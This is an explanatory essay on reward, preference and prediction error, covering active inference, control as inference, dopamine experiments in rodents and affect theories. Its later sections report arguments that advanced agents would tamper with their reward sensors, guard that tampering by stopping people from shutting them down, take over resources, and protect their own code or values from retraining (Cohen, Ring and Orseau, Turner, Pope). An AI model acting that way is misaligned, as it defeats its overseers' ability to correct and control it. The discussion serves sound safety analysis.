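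Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent drawn to dark rooms would enter one with just as much "optimism". The information term gives an agent a reason to explore unfamiliar surroundings, but only until there is nothing left to learn.

### How close preferences come to rewards

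Da Costa and colleagues, whose group includes Friston, give the most precise account of when active inference maximises reward. They turn a reward function R into a preference:

C(s) ∝ exp(R(s)/β)

The *temperature* β, which was 1 in the warm–cold example, sets how sharply the preference favours high rewards. They prove that as β approaches zero, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks one that keeps its options open and leads to informative observations. The proof assumes that the agent knows how the environment works and infers states exactly.

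Even then, the standard planning method is guaranteed to find the best policy only when planning one step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose one action leads at random to one of two rooms, with a reward of 1 behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in the other. Any fixed plan, such as "go in, then left", gets 0.5 on average, so the planner would choose a safe alternative worth 0.6. An agent that looks around before choosing a door would get 1. A recursive method called sophisticated inference lets later actions depend on what the agent observes, and it is optimal over any finite number of steps.

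The paper nonetheless maintains that the two frameworks differ in their philosophy and in how they handle exploration. Reinforcement learning starts from maximising reward and often adds exploration bonuses by hand, whereas in active inference exploration comes from the objective itself. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) give this contrast less weight in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. They note that although active inference tries to do without reward, someone still has to specify the agents' preferences, because the agents generally cannot learn which preferences to have. Choosing the preferences, they write, "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In larger applications, researchers often include the environment's reward in the observation and make high values preferred, much as AIXI includes reward in its percepts.

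In their own experiment, the choice of preferences affected how quickly and reliably agents learned to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. All ten agents with a strong preference for a particular square at each step reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents with a preference only for the final square learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering.

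Torresan and colleagues trace such failures to the risk term, which can favour plans because the agent does not know where they lead. Suppose the preference assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A plan that certainly ends on a wrong square has a risk of −ln 0.01 = 4.61, while a plan that is equally likely to end on any of the nine squares has a risk of 1.91. Most of this advantage comes from the spread of the prediction, and the rest comes from the one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal. Favouring uncertain plans encourages the agent to try unfamiliar ones, which can be useful, but it also makes some plans look like good ways to reach the goal when they are not.

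The spread matters because risk includes the entropy of the predicted states, and ordinary rewards have no such term. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, work out the consequence. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state, so a state visited twice as often contributes twice as much. Expected free energy is a curved (convex) function of these frequencies, and no fixed reward function reproduces it in general. What it does have is a local reward for the current policy:

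r(s′) = ln(preference for s′) − ln q(s′) − 1

Here q(s′) is the probability that an agent following the current policy will be in s′ at that step. Suppose two rooms are equally preferred and the agent visits room A with probability 0.8 and room B with probability 0.2. The term −ln q is 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B, so the agent has an incentive to visit B more. If it switched to B altogether, the incentive would reverse. The objective is lowest at an even split. With a fixed reward that was the same in both rooms, every split would give the same expected reward.

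A preference is therefore equivalent to a reward only in the part of the objective that scores outcomes. As β shrinks, rewards come to outweigh the entropy term, which is why Da Costa and colleagues' result holds in the limit. Milosevic and colleagues also show that refitting the world model to the agent's own experience complicates this further, because the policy then affects the data, the data affect the model, and the model affects the policy.

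### Control as inference

A related approach, control as inference, starts with rewards and turns them into probabilities. The agent supposes that the outcome will be good and infers which actions would probably have led to it. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a state with reward R gets a weight proportional to exp(R) and the agent infers its actions from the weighted model.

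Taken literally, this makes the agent too optimistic. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average reward is only 0.5. But inference weights each action by the average of e raised to the reward, which is 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 15.7 for the gamble and e¹ = 2.7 for the safe action. Starting from equal odds, inference therefore gives the gamble a probability of 85%. This happens because conditioning on success assumes good luck that the agent cannot bring about.

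Nuijten and colleagues adopt an earlier correction that changes the inference problem so that the agent can choose its actions but not their random outcomes. The corrected problem is equivalent to maximising expected reward. To get active inference, they add terms for the value of information. In three grid worlds, planning with both the correction and the added terms outperformed versions that left out either one. So "planning is inference" is true only of a suitably modified inference problem, not of ordinary Bayesian conditioning on success.

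For a choice among actions with known expected rewards, the approach leads to a simple rule called the soft update:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

π₀ is the policy before the update and r(a) is the expected reward of action a. The result is the policy that maximises E[r] − β KL[π ‖ π₀], the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from π₀. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, while a small β puts almost all the probability on the best action. Milosevic and colleagues minimise expected free energy with a series of such updates, recalculating the local reward each time the policy changes. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives a direct link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which favours varied behaviour as well as reward. Expected free energy reduces to that objective if preferences are proportional to exp(r/β) and the world model is deterministic and perfectly known, so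 that the information term drops out.

### When a soft update is a Bayesian update

The soft update looks like Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, gives a condition for the resemblance to be exact. The old policy P(a | y) and the new policy P(a | y, z) must both come from a single joint probability distribution over the context y, the action a and the signal z that prompts the update.

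If no later rewards are at stake, the condition implies

[r(a) − V]/β = ln[P(a | y, z) / P(a | y)]

For a given context and signal, V is the same for every action. The right-hand side measures how much the signal raises or lowers the probability of the action. In this special case, the part of the reward that changes behaviour is evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose actions A and B are equally likely at first. A signal then arrives that has probability 0.4 if the action is A and 0.1 if it is B. Bayes' rule raises A's probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. With β = 1, a soft update gives the same answer if A's reward exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

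The rewards could be 1.39 and 0, 11.39 and 10, or −8.61 and −10. Adding the same amount to both changes V by that amount and multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. This is true of every soft update. Under the Bayesian condition, the evidence also fixes the difference between the rewards, so a designer who has settled on the joint distribution cannot choose that difference freely.

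Bayesian updating also constrains how responses to different signals relate to each other. Any single soft update in one context can be written as a Bayesian update if we invent a signal with suitable probabilities. But one distribution has to account for all the signals that might arrive, so the updated policies, weighted by how often each signal occurs, must average back to the original policy. In the example, the signal arrives a quarter of the time and raises A to 0.8, so its absence must lower A to 0.4, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. A system whose rewards favour A whatever signal arrives is therefore not doing Bayesian inference from the signal, even if its update resembles Bayes' rule. Ortega adds that when value depends only on what is known, and not on the order in which it was learned, the rewards for updating actions on signals must agree with those for updating signals on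 actions.

The missing baseline can differ between contexts. Suppose the robot works in two buildings, and in each a signal raises its chance of choosing A over B from 50% to 80%. With β = 1, the rewards for A and B could be 1.39 and 0 in both buildings, or 1.39 and 0 in the first and 101.39 and 100 in the second. Someone who watched only these choices would know that A was worth 1.39 more than B in each building, but not which building brought more reward.

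## Sensory and reward signals in the brain

Someone who watches only a robot's choices has to infer its rewards. In animals, researchers can also record dopamine, a chemical signal that seems to track reward and that midbrain neurons release into many other regions of the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons carry a reward prediction error, much like the δ of temporal-difference learning.

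On this account, an unexpected reward produces a burst of dopamine. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead. If the reward then fails to arrive, dopamine falls below its usual level. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports the first part of this pattern in 14 rats that heard a sound followed by two sugar pellets. Over six sessions, the dopamine peak at the pellets shrank and the peak at the sound grew.

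Costa and colleagues point out that the 1997 proposal assumes dopamine reflects only errors about value, not errors about the sensory properties of events. If a rat expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes just as much, the reward prediction error is zero.

### A new flavour of equal value

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* (2024). Rats sniffed an odour at a port and then went to one of two wells, where they received one or three drops of chocolate or vanilla milk. Every 60 to 100 trials, the researchers changed either the number of drops or the flavour at each well. The rats had no preference between the flavours.

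In five control rats, 46 of 80 probable dopamine neurons, identified by the shape of their electrical spikes, fired more for reward. These neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived and less when an expected drop did not. They also fired more when the flavour changed, and this response faded as the rats got used to the new flavour.

A signal for errors in total value would not have changed with the flavour. But an unexpected flavour may attract attention whatever its value, so salience could explain the extra firing. Value could also explain it if the brain predicts each kind of reward separately. A switch from chocolate to vanilla would then produce a negative error for chocolate and a positive one for vanilla, even though the two errors cancel out in total value.

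The researchers also studied nine other rats with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and mapping, and nine more with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to predict specific outcomes. They damaged only the side of the brain they recorded from, and the rats still chose normally. Dopamine neurons did not respond to a change of flavour in either group. Their firing stayed low after hippocampal damage, as in control rats used to a flavour, and stayed high after orbitofrontal damage, as in control rats that had just met a new one. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the neurons are "blind" to changes in identity without the hippocampus and "constantly surprised" without the orbitofrontal cortex.

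The recordings show two flat levels of firing, one higher than the other, and interpreting the higher level as a persistent error depends on the comparison with control rats. In people, magnetic stimulation designed to disrupt the orbitofrontal cortex also prolonged the midbrain's response to a change in a reward's identity, which gives this interpretation some support. In the rats, orbitofrontal damage had a different effect on errors about the number of drops. The neurons still increased their firing for an extra drop, but by less than in controls, and they no longer reduced it when a drop was missing. This suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex matters more for predicting what a reward will be than how much it is worth.

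The hippocampus seems to help the animal work out which situation it is in. In Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, the number and timing of reward drops changed between blocks of trials, with no signal to mark the change. Among reward-responsive neurons, 13 of 44 in control rats responded significantly to better-than-expected rewards, compared with 5 of 66 in rats with hippocampal damage. Responses to the odours that predicted reward stayed largely normal in the damaged rats. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the rat has to infer a hidden state, the current block. Even an error about reward therefore depends on an inference from observations. The two studies used the same control and hippocampal-damaged rats, so their agreement extends the finding to a second task but not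 to new animals.

### Errors about neutral sounds

Flavour experiments always involve a reward, so Costa and colleagues first played rats pairs of sounds with no food. Sound A came before sound B, and sound C before sound D. Each sound lasted ten seconds, and each pair played 12 times over two sessions. The researchers measured light from a sensor that glows when it binds dopamine. The sensor was in the nucleus accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum, two parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward.

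At first all four sounds produced similar peaks, which shrank with repetition. The peaks for B and D, which the rats could predict from the sound before, shrank faster and further. The researchers then changed the pairs for two more groups of male rats and recorded only in the nucleus accumbens.

| Test | Rats | Order of sounds | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 14 | A then B, C then D | Falls more for B and D than for A and C |
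| Order reversed | 5 | B then A, D then C | Returns at once for B and D |
| Second sounds exchanged | 6 | A then D, C then B | Returns for B and D, but more slowly |

Novelty alone cannot explain these results, because B and D were as familiar as A and C and still produced a response when they came unexpectedly. Swapping the second sounds also rules out the explanation that any second sound produces less dopamine. The evidence from that test is weaker, though, because it involved only six rats and the response built up over several seconds. Because the response was slow, the researchers chose to measure it between one and three seconds after the sound began.

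Next, B came with food and D did not. The same recording sites then showed ordinary reward prediction errors, more clearly in the nucleus accumbens. In a final test, six control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C. Neither sound had ever come with food, so the rats must have combined what they knew about A and B with what they knew about B and food. Their dopamine responses to A and C did not differ, which the researchers had not expected because dopamine neurons had fired more to A in earlier recordings. The researchers had used a drug to suppress the orbitofrontal cortex in eight other rats. These rats behaved no differently during A and C, and their dopamine response to A was smaller than in controls.

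The neutral sounds might have had some value to the rats, either because new sounds carry information or because the rats had learned during earlier training that sounds tend to come before food. Costa and colleagues reply that sounds trained in this way do not act as rewards in other experiments. They add that if A and C had been rewarding in themselves, like food, the responses to them should have grown with repetition instead of shrinking.

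The second reply works less well against a curiosity reward. If the brain rewards surprise, B and D would lose their dopamine response faster than A and C. The recordings would then show a reward prediction error after all, with surprise as part of the reward. Salience could also explain the recordings if it includes unexpectedness. The researchers accept this, but point out that computing that kind of salience would require the brain to compare the sound with a prediction.

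Whatever its source, the recorded signal carries less information than a full sensory prediction error. The light from the sensor gives one number for a patch of brain. That number can rise when the wrong sound plays, but it cannot show which sound was expected. Individual neurons may carry more detail. Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the pattern of firing across dopamine neurons depended on which reward was unexpected.

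### Sensory intensity and reward error

Dopamine can also respond to the physical strength of a stimulus. This *sensory intensity* differs from a sensory prediction error because a loud noise is still loud when an animal expects it. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mixture of intensity and reward prediction error could account for dopamine signals in different brain regions.

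Seven thirsty mice learned to expect a drop of water after a tone. In 14 recording sessions, they sometimes got water after the tone, sometimes water without the tone, and sometimes the tone without water. On other trials they got an unpleasant puff of air, either alone or after the tone. Air puffs after the tone made the mice lick less in anticipation on the next trials, yet air puffs raised dopamine at all four sites, where a pure reward prediction error should have fallen. Dopamine did fall in the two striatal regions, the dorsal striatum and the lateral nucleus accumbens, when the water failed to arrive.

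The researchers modelled each response as a weighted sum:

dopamine response = β_R × reward prediction error + β_S × sensory intensity

Suppose an unexpected drop of water has a reward error of 1 and an intensity of 1, while an air puff has a reward error of −1 and an intensity of 3. A region with β_R = 1 and β_S = 0.5 has a response of 1.5 to the water and 0.5 to the puff. A second region with β_R = 0.2 and the same β_S has a response of 0.7 to the water and 1.3 to the puff. The second region responds more to the unpleasant puff than to the water because it gives less weight to reward error.

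In the recordings, air puffs similarly produced less dopamine than water in the striatal regions but more in the medial prefrontal cortex. The sensory weight did not differ significantly between regions, while the reward weight was larger in the striatum than in the prefrontal cortex or the basolateral amygdala. Sensory intensity therefore makes up a larger share of the mixture in the last two regions, which is what Bouchard and colleagues mean when they write that these regions favour it. The sensory component arrived about 50 milliseconds before the reward component, which fits the idea that the brain detects an event before evaluating it.

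The model's ability to separate the two components depends on its assumptions. The researchers assumed that an air puff is a stronger stimulus than a small drop of water, without measuring how strong they felt to the mice. The two components were also correlated (−0.62), largely because air puffs had extreme values on both. When the researchers set the reward error for all air puffs to zero, the correlation weakened to −0.30 and the differences between regions changed little. Long training made the stimuli less novel, but a familiar air puff can still be unexpected, so the "sensory" component may include some prediction error. Neither component easily explains why dopamine rose in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex when water failed to arrive.

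The researchers also varied the size of unexpected drops from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine rose with drop size in every region, but more consistently in the striatum. They treat this as independent support for the larger reward weight there, reasoning that the sensory properties stayed constant. But a larger drop is also a larger physical stimulus, so the test doesn't fully separate reward from intensity.

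### When a bad taste becomes a good one

The same taste can also change from unpleasant to pleasant when the body's needs change, an effect called *alliesthesia*. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of seawater, which normally tastes nasty but is rewarding to an animal that lacks sodium.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether such a change would carry over to a cue before the animal tasted the salt again. They taught about a dozen rats that one metal lever and a sound came before a squirt of salt solution into the mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever.

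After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

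The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day. They then licked their lips and paws as they did for sugar, and gaped less than half as often as before. Several days after their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since.

Temporal-difference learning with one stored value for each cue cannot explain the first approach. If the lever has a learned value of −1, that value stays at −1 until new experience changes it, so the rat should keep away. Including the body's condition in the state doesn't help, because the rat has no experience of the lever while short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes a cue's appeal from what the animal has learned and its current bodily state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had earlier given a mathematical version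 of this idea.

An agent that plans ahead could behave the same way if it could look up the reward for salt in a body short of sodium. The rats could not have learned that reward from experience, because all the strong salt they had tasted was disgusting. Some inherited mechanism must have linked the need for sodium to the taste of salt, or to their memory of it. The critic described by Singh and colleagues gets only a prediction of the taste from the lever.

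The researchers observed approach, nibbling and movements of the mouth and paws, which they interpreted as "wanting" and "liking". In separate groups of rats, they also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, Fos rose to several times its normal level in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. This shows that the area was active, but not whether the activity caused the approach or represented an error.

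*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study, provides more direct evidence that the reward signal changes. It recorded dopamine neurons while rats tasted salt. The neurons' activity normally fell below baseline, but after sodium depletion it rose to higher peaks than the researchers had earlier seen for sugar. The dopamine response to a taste can therefore change from a dip to a peak while the detected taste stays the same.

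### Should reward train the senses?

Byrnes argues in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that if the brain computes reward partly from its perceptions, training those perceptions to increase reward would be risky. A person who opens a school report and finds top grades feels rewarded, but only because the cortex can read the report. If reward also trained the parts of the cortex that do the reading, they would learn to see top grades on every report, which Byrnes calls wishful thinking.

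He thinks sensory areas learn mainly by predicting their inputs, which avoids the problem because a false perception leads to bad predictions. Prediction errors also contain more information than a single reward. He finds some support in anatomy. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum and are central to reinforcement learning, send signals to the frontal lobe but mostly not to the lobes that handle sensory input. He concedes one exception, the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. He later limited his claim to low-level sensory processing and to direct effects of reward, and warned that he might no longer endorse everything in the essay.

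Activity in the primary visual cortex varies with reward. In one experiment, monkeys looked at dots whose colours indicated different rewards, and neurons in this area responded differently depending on the reward. Byrnes attributes this to attention, because the monkeys probably looked harder at the more valuable dots. The effects of reward and attention appeared at about the same time and were strong in the same neurons. In another experiment, activity in rats' visual cortex marked the time when they expected water. When the researchers changed the timing, the activity shifted too, unless they had blocked the chemical acetylcholine. Byrnes thinks acetylcholine sets how fast the cortex learns and does not signal reward. Neither experiment settles whether visual neurons learn to increase reward.

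One commenter on the essay objected that learning a skill often means learning to see as an expert does, which suggests that reward shapes perception. Byrnes replied that reward could direct attention to useful details, which sensory areas would then learn to predict more finely. Another commenter pointed out that programs trained only on the score of an Atari game learn good visual features. Byrnes answered that the score comes from the game, not from the program's own perceptions. The program can also try again after misreading the screen and losing, while an animal that misreads a cliff may die. That commenter still saw no basic obstacle to reward shaping perception, because a reward for good grades could also train the cortex to read reports more accurately.

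The dopamine recordings do not show which is correct. Costa and colleagues found signals in the striatum that resembled errors about sounds, but did not record from the auditory cortex. If dopamine carries errors about neutral events, finding it in a sensory area would not by itself show that reward trains perception there.

### Affect as perception

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav treats value as part of perception. He defines *affect* as feeling that varies continuously, for example from bad to good and from calm to excited, and he includes mild everyday feelings as well as strong emotions. He suggests that every situation a person experiences, remembers or imagines has an affective quality, much as a visible object has colour and depth. On this view, people act to reach situations they expect to feel better and avoid those they expect to feel worse, without needing a separate,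 unemotional estimate of value.

*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a March 2026 talk in which Shenhav compared affect to the middle stages of vision. The visual system finds edges, then builds surfaces, then recognises objects. Similarly, the brain might turn signals from the body into affect, and affect into emotions such as anger or joy.

An audience member pointed out an important limit to the comparison, and Shenhav agreed. Vision can be wrong about the world, but nothing outside a person determines how good a situation should feel. Shenhav thinks people can be wrong about what will happen and how it will feel, but not about how they feel now. He expects mistakes about what will happen to be more common than many researchers assume. For example, someone looking forward to a holiday may be right about how the beach will feel but forget that the children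 will still need dressing every morning.

Another participant, Rosa Cao, asked whether this was just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav partly agreed, since both have a single measure of value. But he said standard reinforcement learning relies on fixed goals and values learned in advance, while his account needs only the few outcomes a person has in mind at the moment. A reinforcement learner that plans over a short horizon would come close to his account.

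The salt experiment fits the hypothesis if the lever makes rats anticipate a taste that would now feel good. It fits Robinson and Berridge's account equally well, and rats can't report what they anticipate. Evidence from people is still indirect. The 2025 study *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment on cognitive control* found that the brain circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted their feelings. This would be expected whether feelings drive action or merely accompany it.

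Shenhav also described a study in which people listed their goals for the next day and rated how they would feel about the results of pursuing each goal or leaving it undone. Expected bad feelings about leaving a goal undone were a better predictor of what people pursued than expected good feelings about achieving it. Such studies can test the hypothesis because they measure expected feelings separately from choices. If researchers inferred the feelings from the choices, any behaviour would fit the hypothesis.

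## Why observed rewards leave the goal ambiguous

Many different feelings can fit the same choices, and many different goals can fit the same rewards. In the heated room, the robot earns 1 for a warm reading, minus the cost of its action. A robot that maximises the reward it receives compares two averages:

heating: 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7

lamp: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

It therefore chooses the lamp, but the designers wanted a warm room. If they could give the reward of 1 for a warm room instead of a warm reading, heating would still earn 0.7 on average, while the lamp would earn −0.1, because using it subtracts 0.1 from the reward and leaves the room cold.

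The designers could make heating the better choice by setting a penalty of more than 0.3 for using the lamp. That would only deal with this lamp, and any other way of warming the thermometer with a smaller penalty would bring the problem back.

As long as the robot uses only the heater, the two ways of scoring give the same number on every trial. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar case, in which a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on a plate. Learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate, but only while the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is there.

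### Two models that fit the same data

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would face this ambiguity even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

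The agent doesn't start with a model of the world, so it has to work out what its rewards depend on. At least two models fit its experience. In the distant-cause model, which Cohen calls "distal", the reward equals the number on the box. In the sensor-input model, which he calls "proximal", the reward equals the number the camera records. Both explain every past reward equally well if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

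The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper. In the heated room, the lamp does the same job as the paper:

| Trial | Room | Reading | Reward predicted from the room | Reward predicted from the reading | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating works | warm | warm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heating fails | cold | cold | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
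| Lamp | cold | warm | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single trial with the lamp refutes the distant-cause model, but no trial could refute the sensor-input model in the same way, because the room affects the reward only through the thermometer. Cohen and colleagues make the point more generally. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

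Designers might try to correct the agent by showing it examples of rewards that don't count. Suppose they press a button to cancel the reward whenever paper covers the camera. The agent can then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Penalties for using the lamp would have the same weakness as Byrnes's penalty for lying, since they apply only when supervisors notice. Cohen thinks enough corrections of this kind might make the sensor-input model too complicated for an agent ever to consider, and he would like researchers to study whether this could work.

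### From ambiguity to tampering

An agent that considers both models could keep heating the room. The argument needs further assumptions to show that it would tamper with its sensor instead. Cohen lists six in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and discusses where each might fail.

| | Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | A narrow task that an agent can master without asking where reward comes from |
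| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | An agent built to expect the worst from unfamiliar actions |
| 3 | It has no large initial bias against the sensor-input model | A chess program that has only ever seen chess |
| 4 | It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or that has stopped learning |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until its task ends |
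| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win | An agent not much more capable than people |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the agent will run the experiment and then pursue the sensor's input. A calculation for the heated room shows how much depends on the third and fourth. Suppose the robot has N trials left, each starting with a cold room, and gives the sensor-input model a probability p. If the distant-cause model is right, trying the lamp once costs 0.8, because the robot gets −0.1 instead of 0.7. If the sensor-input model is right, the robot gains 0.2 on every trial from then on. The test is worthwhile if 0.2Np is more than 0.8(1 − p), or

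N > 4(1 − p)/p

If p is 50%, the robot should try the lamp if it has more than four trials left. If p is 1%, it needs more than 396 trials, and if p is one in a billion, it needs about four billion. A robot that considers only its next three rewards should not try the lamp even if p is 50%.

This is why Cohen excludes the chess program. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a far simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, so the program would give the second model almost no weight. An agent that does useful work in the physical world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so adding "my reward comes from this camera" makes its model only slightly more complicated.

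Assumptions 5 and 6 make the conclusion catastrophic. A robot that prefers the lamp also has a reason to stop people from taking the lamp away. Cohen argues that an agent planning over a very long time would use every available resource to protect its reward, even if this only reduced the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. The interviewers suggested that changing a number in its own memory would be easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both, since people would shut down a system they found tampering with itself. For the same reason, he doubts that an agent unable to overpower people would tamper openly.

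In the essay, Cohen says that any of the assumptions could fail, and he is most willing to believe that assumption 2, 3 or 4 could fail for a substantial share of advanced agents. He still puts the overall risk of an existential catastrophe from AI above 35%. That figure is much less certain than the argument about the two models, because it also depends on his guesses about future laws and how careful developers will be.

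### The delusion box

Cohen's agent has to find some paper and get it in front of a camera. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what an agent would do if it could change its inputs at will. They started with an agent much like AIXI and put a "delusion box" between it and its environment:

oₜ = d(oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is the observation the environment produces, oₜ is the observation the agent receives, and d is a program the agent writes as part of its action. At first d leaves observations unchanged. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think it probably has one.

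The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat could press a bar to send a current into the reward centre of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy for agents with a reward signal. In both cases the objective creates the incentive to tamper, because tampering scores higher than doing the task. A system that can foresee this and chooses by that score will therefore tamper.

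Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future. The reward-seeking agent finds the reward among its observations and sets it to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to having a delusion box and r̄ its average reward if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P, since it earns 1 at each step if the box is there. Ignoring the box is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

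P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.7, the threshold is 77%. With an average of 0.2, it falls to 56%, because the agent has less to lose.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that success. Suppose the goal is three warm readings in a row, and the robot needs eight steps to achieve this with the heater. The box can produce the readings in three. Faking them is better if P is more than 2³⁻⁸, or about 3%. Removing the reward channel has not removed the incentive, because the agent still judges success by its observations. (Hibbard's own proposal is to define the utility function on the agent's model of the world.)

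The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It soon programs the box to produce a simple sequence, since the real environment might surprise it. This is the dark-room problem again, except that the agent creates its own predictable observations instead of looking for a dark room.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future date. Suppose it begins with 100 equally likely environments, 20 of which contain a delusion box. By using the box, it can learn that it is in one of those 20, but the box's output comes from a program the agent wrote itself, so the output can't reveal which one. To narrow the 20 down to one, the agent has to observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box constantly.

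They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows its environment. They expect a learning version to behave similarly. It also helps that every environment in their model is a deterministic program, so a surprising observation always rules out some possible environment. In a world with real randomness, an agent that tried to make its history as improbable as possible could keep watching the noisy television indefinitely. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the thermometer alone, but it has no particular reason to heat the room.

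In a later part of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that always sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can leave its other observations unchanged and watch for threats while the delusion box supplies the reward. This supports the step in Cohen's argument from controlling a reward to protecting that control, though the agent in the model has the box without having to acquire it.

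### Does reward become the target?

These agents pursue reward, or some other score, because their designers built them to choose actions that way. A trained neural network may be different. De Font Reaulx writes in slides from 2026 that reward in a standard MDP "teaches and is the target". The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward need not play both roles, and that it will usually only teach.

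His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which change a policy's parameters θ after each action:

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The reward r and the step size α determine how far to move θ. Suppose a simple policy has one number for heating and one for the lamp, and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The numbers start equal, and α is 1. The robot heats the room and receives 0.8. The update raises the number for heating by 0.4 and lowers the number for the lamp by 0.4, so the probability of heating rises from 50% to 69%. The updated policy contains no record of the 0.8 and no instruction to seek more reward.

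In a larger network, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Turner gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot later finds out that a button controls its training, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up. A robot that cares about tidying would leave the button alone, or might take control of it to keep its values from changing, as Turner's colleague Quintin Pope has pointed out.

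Turner also rejects the argument that training for high reward must produce a system that wants reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the heater has the only red switch in the building, training the robot to get reward also trains it to press red switches.

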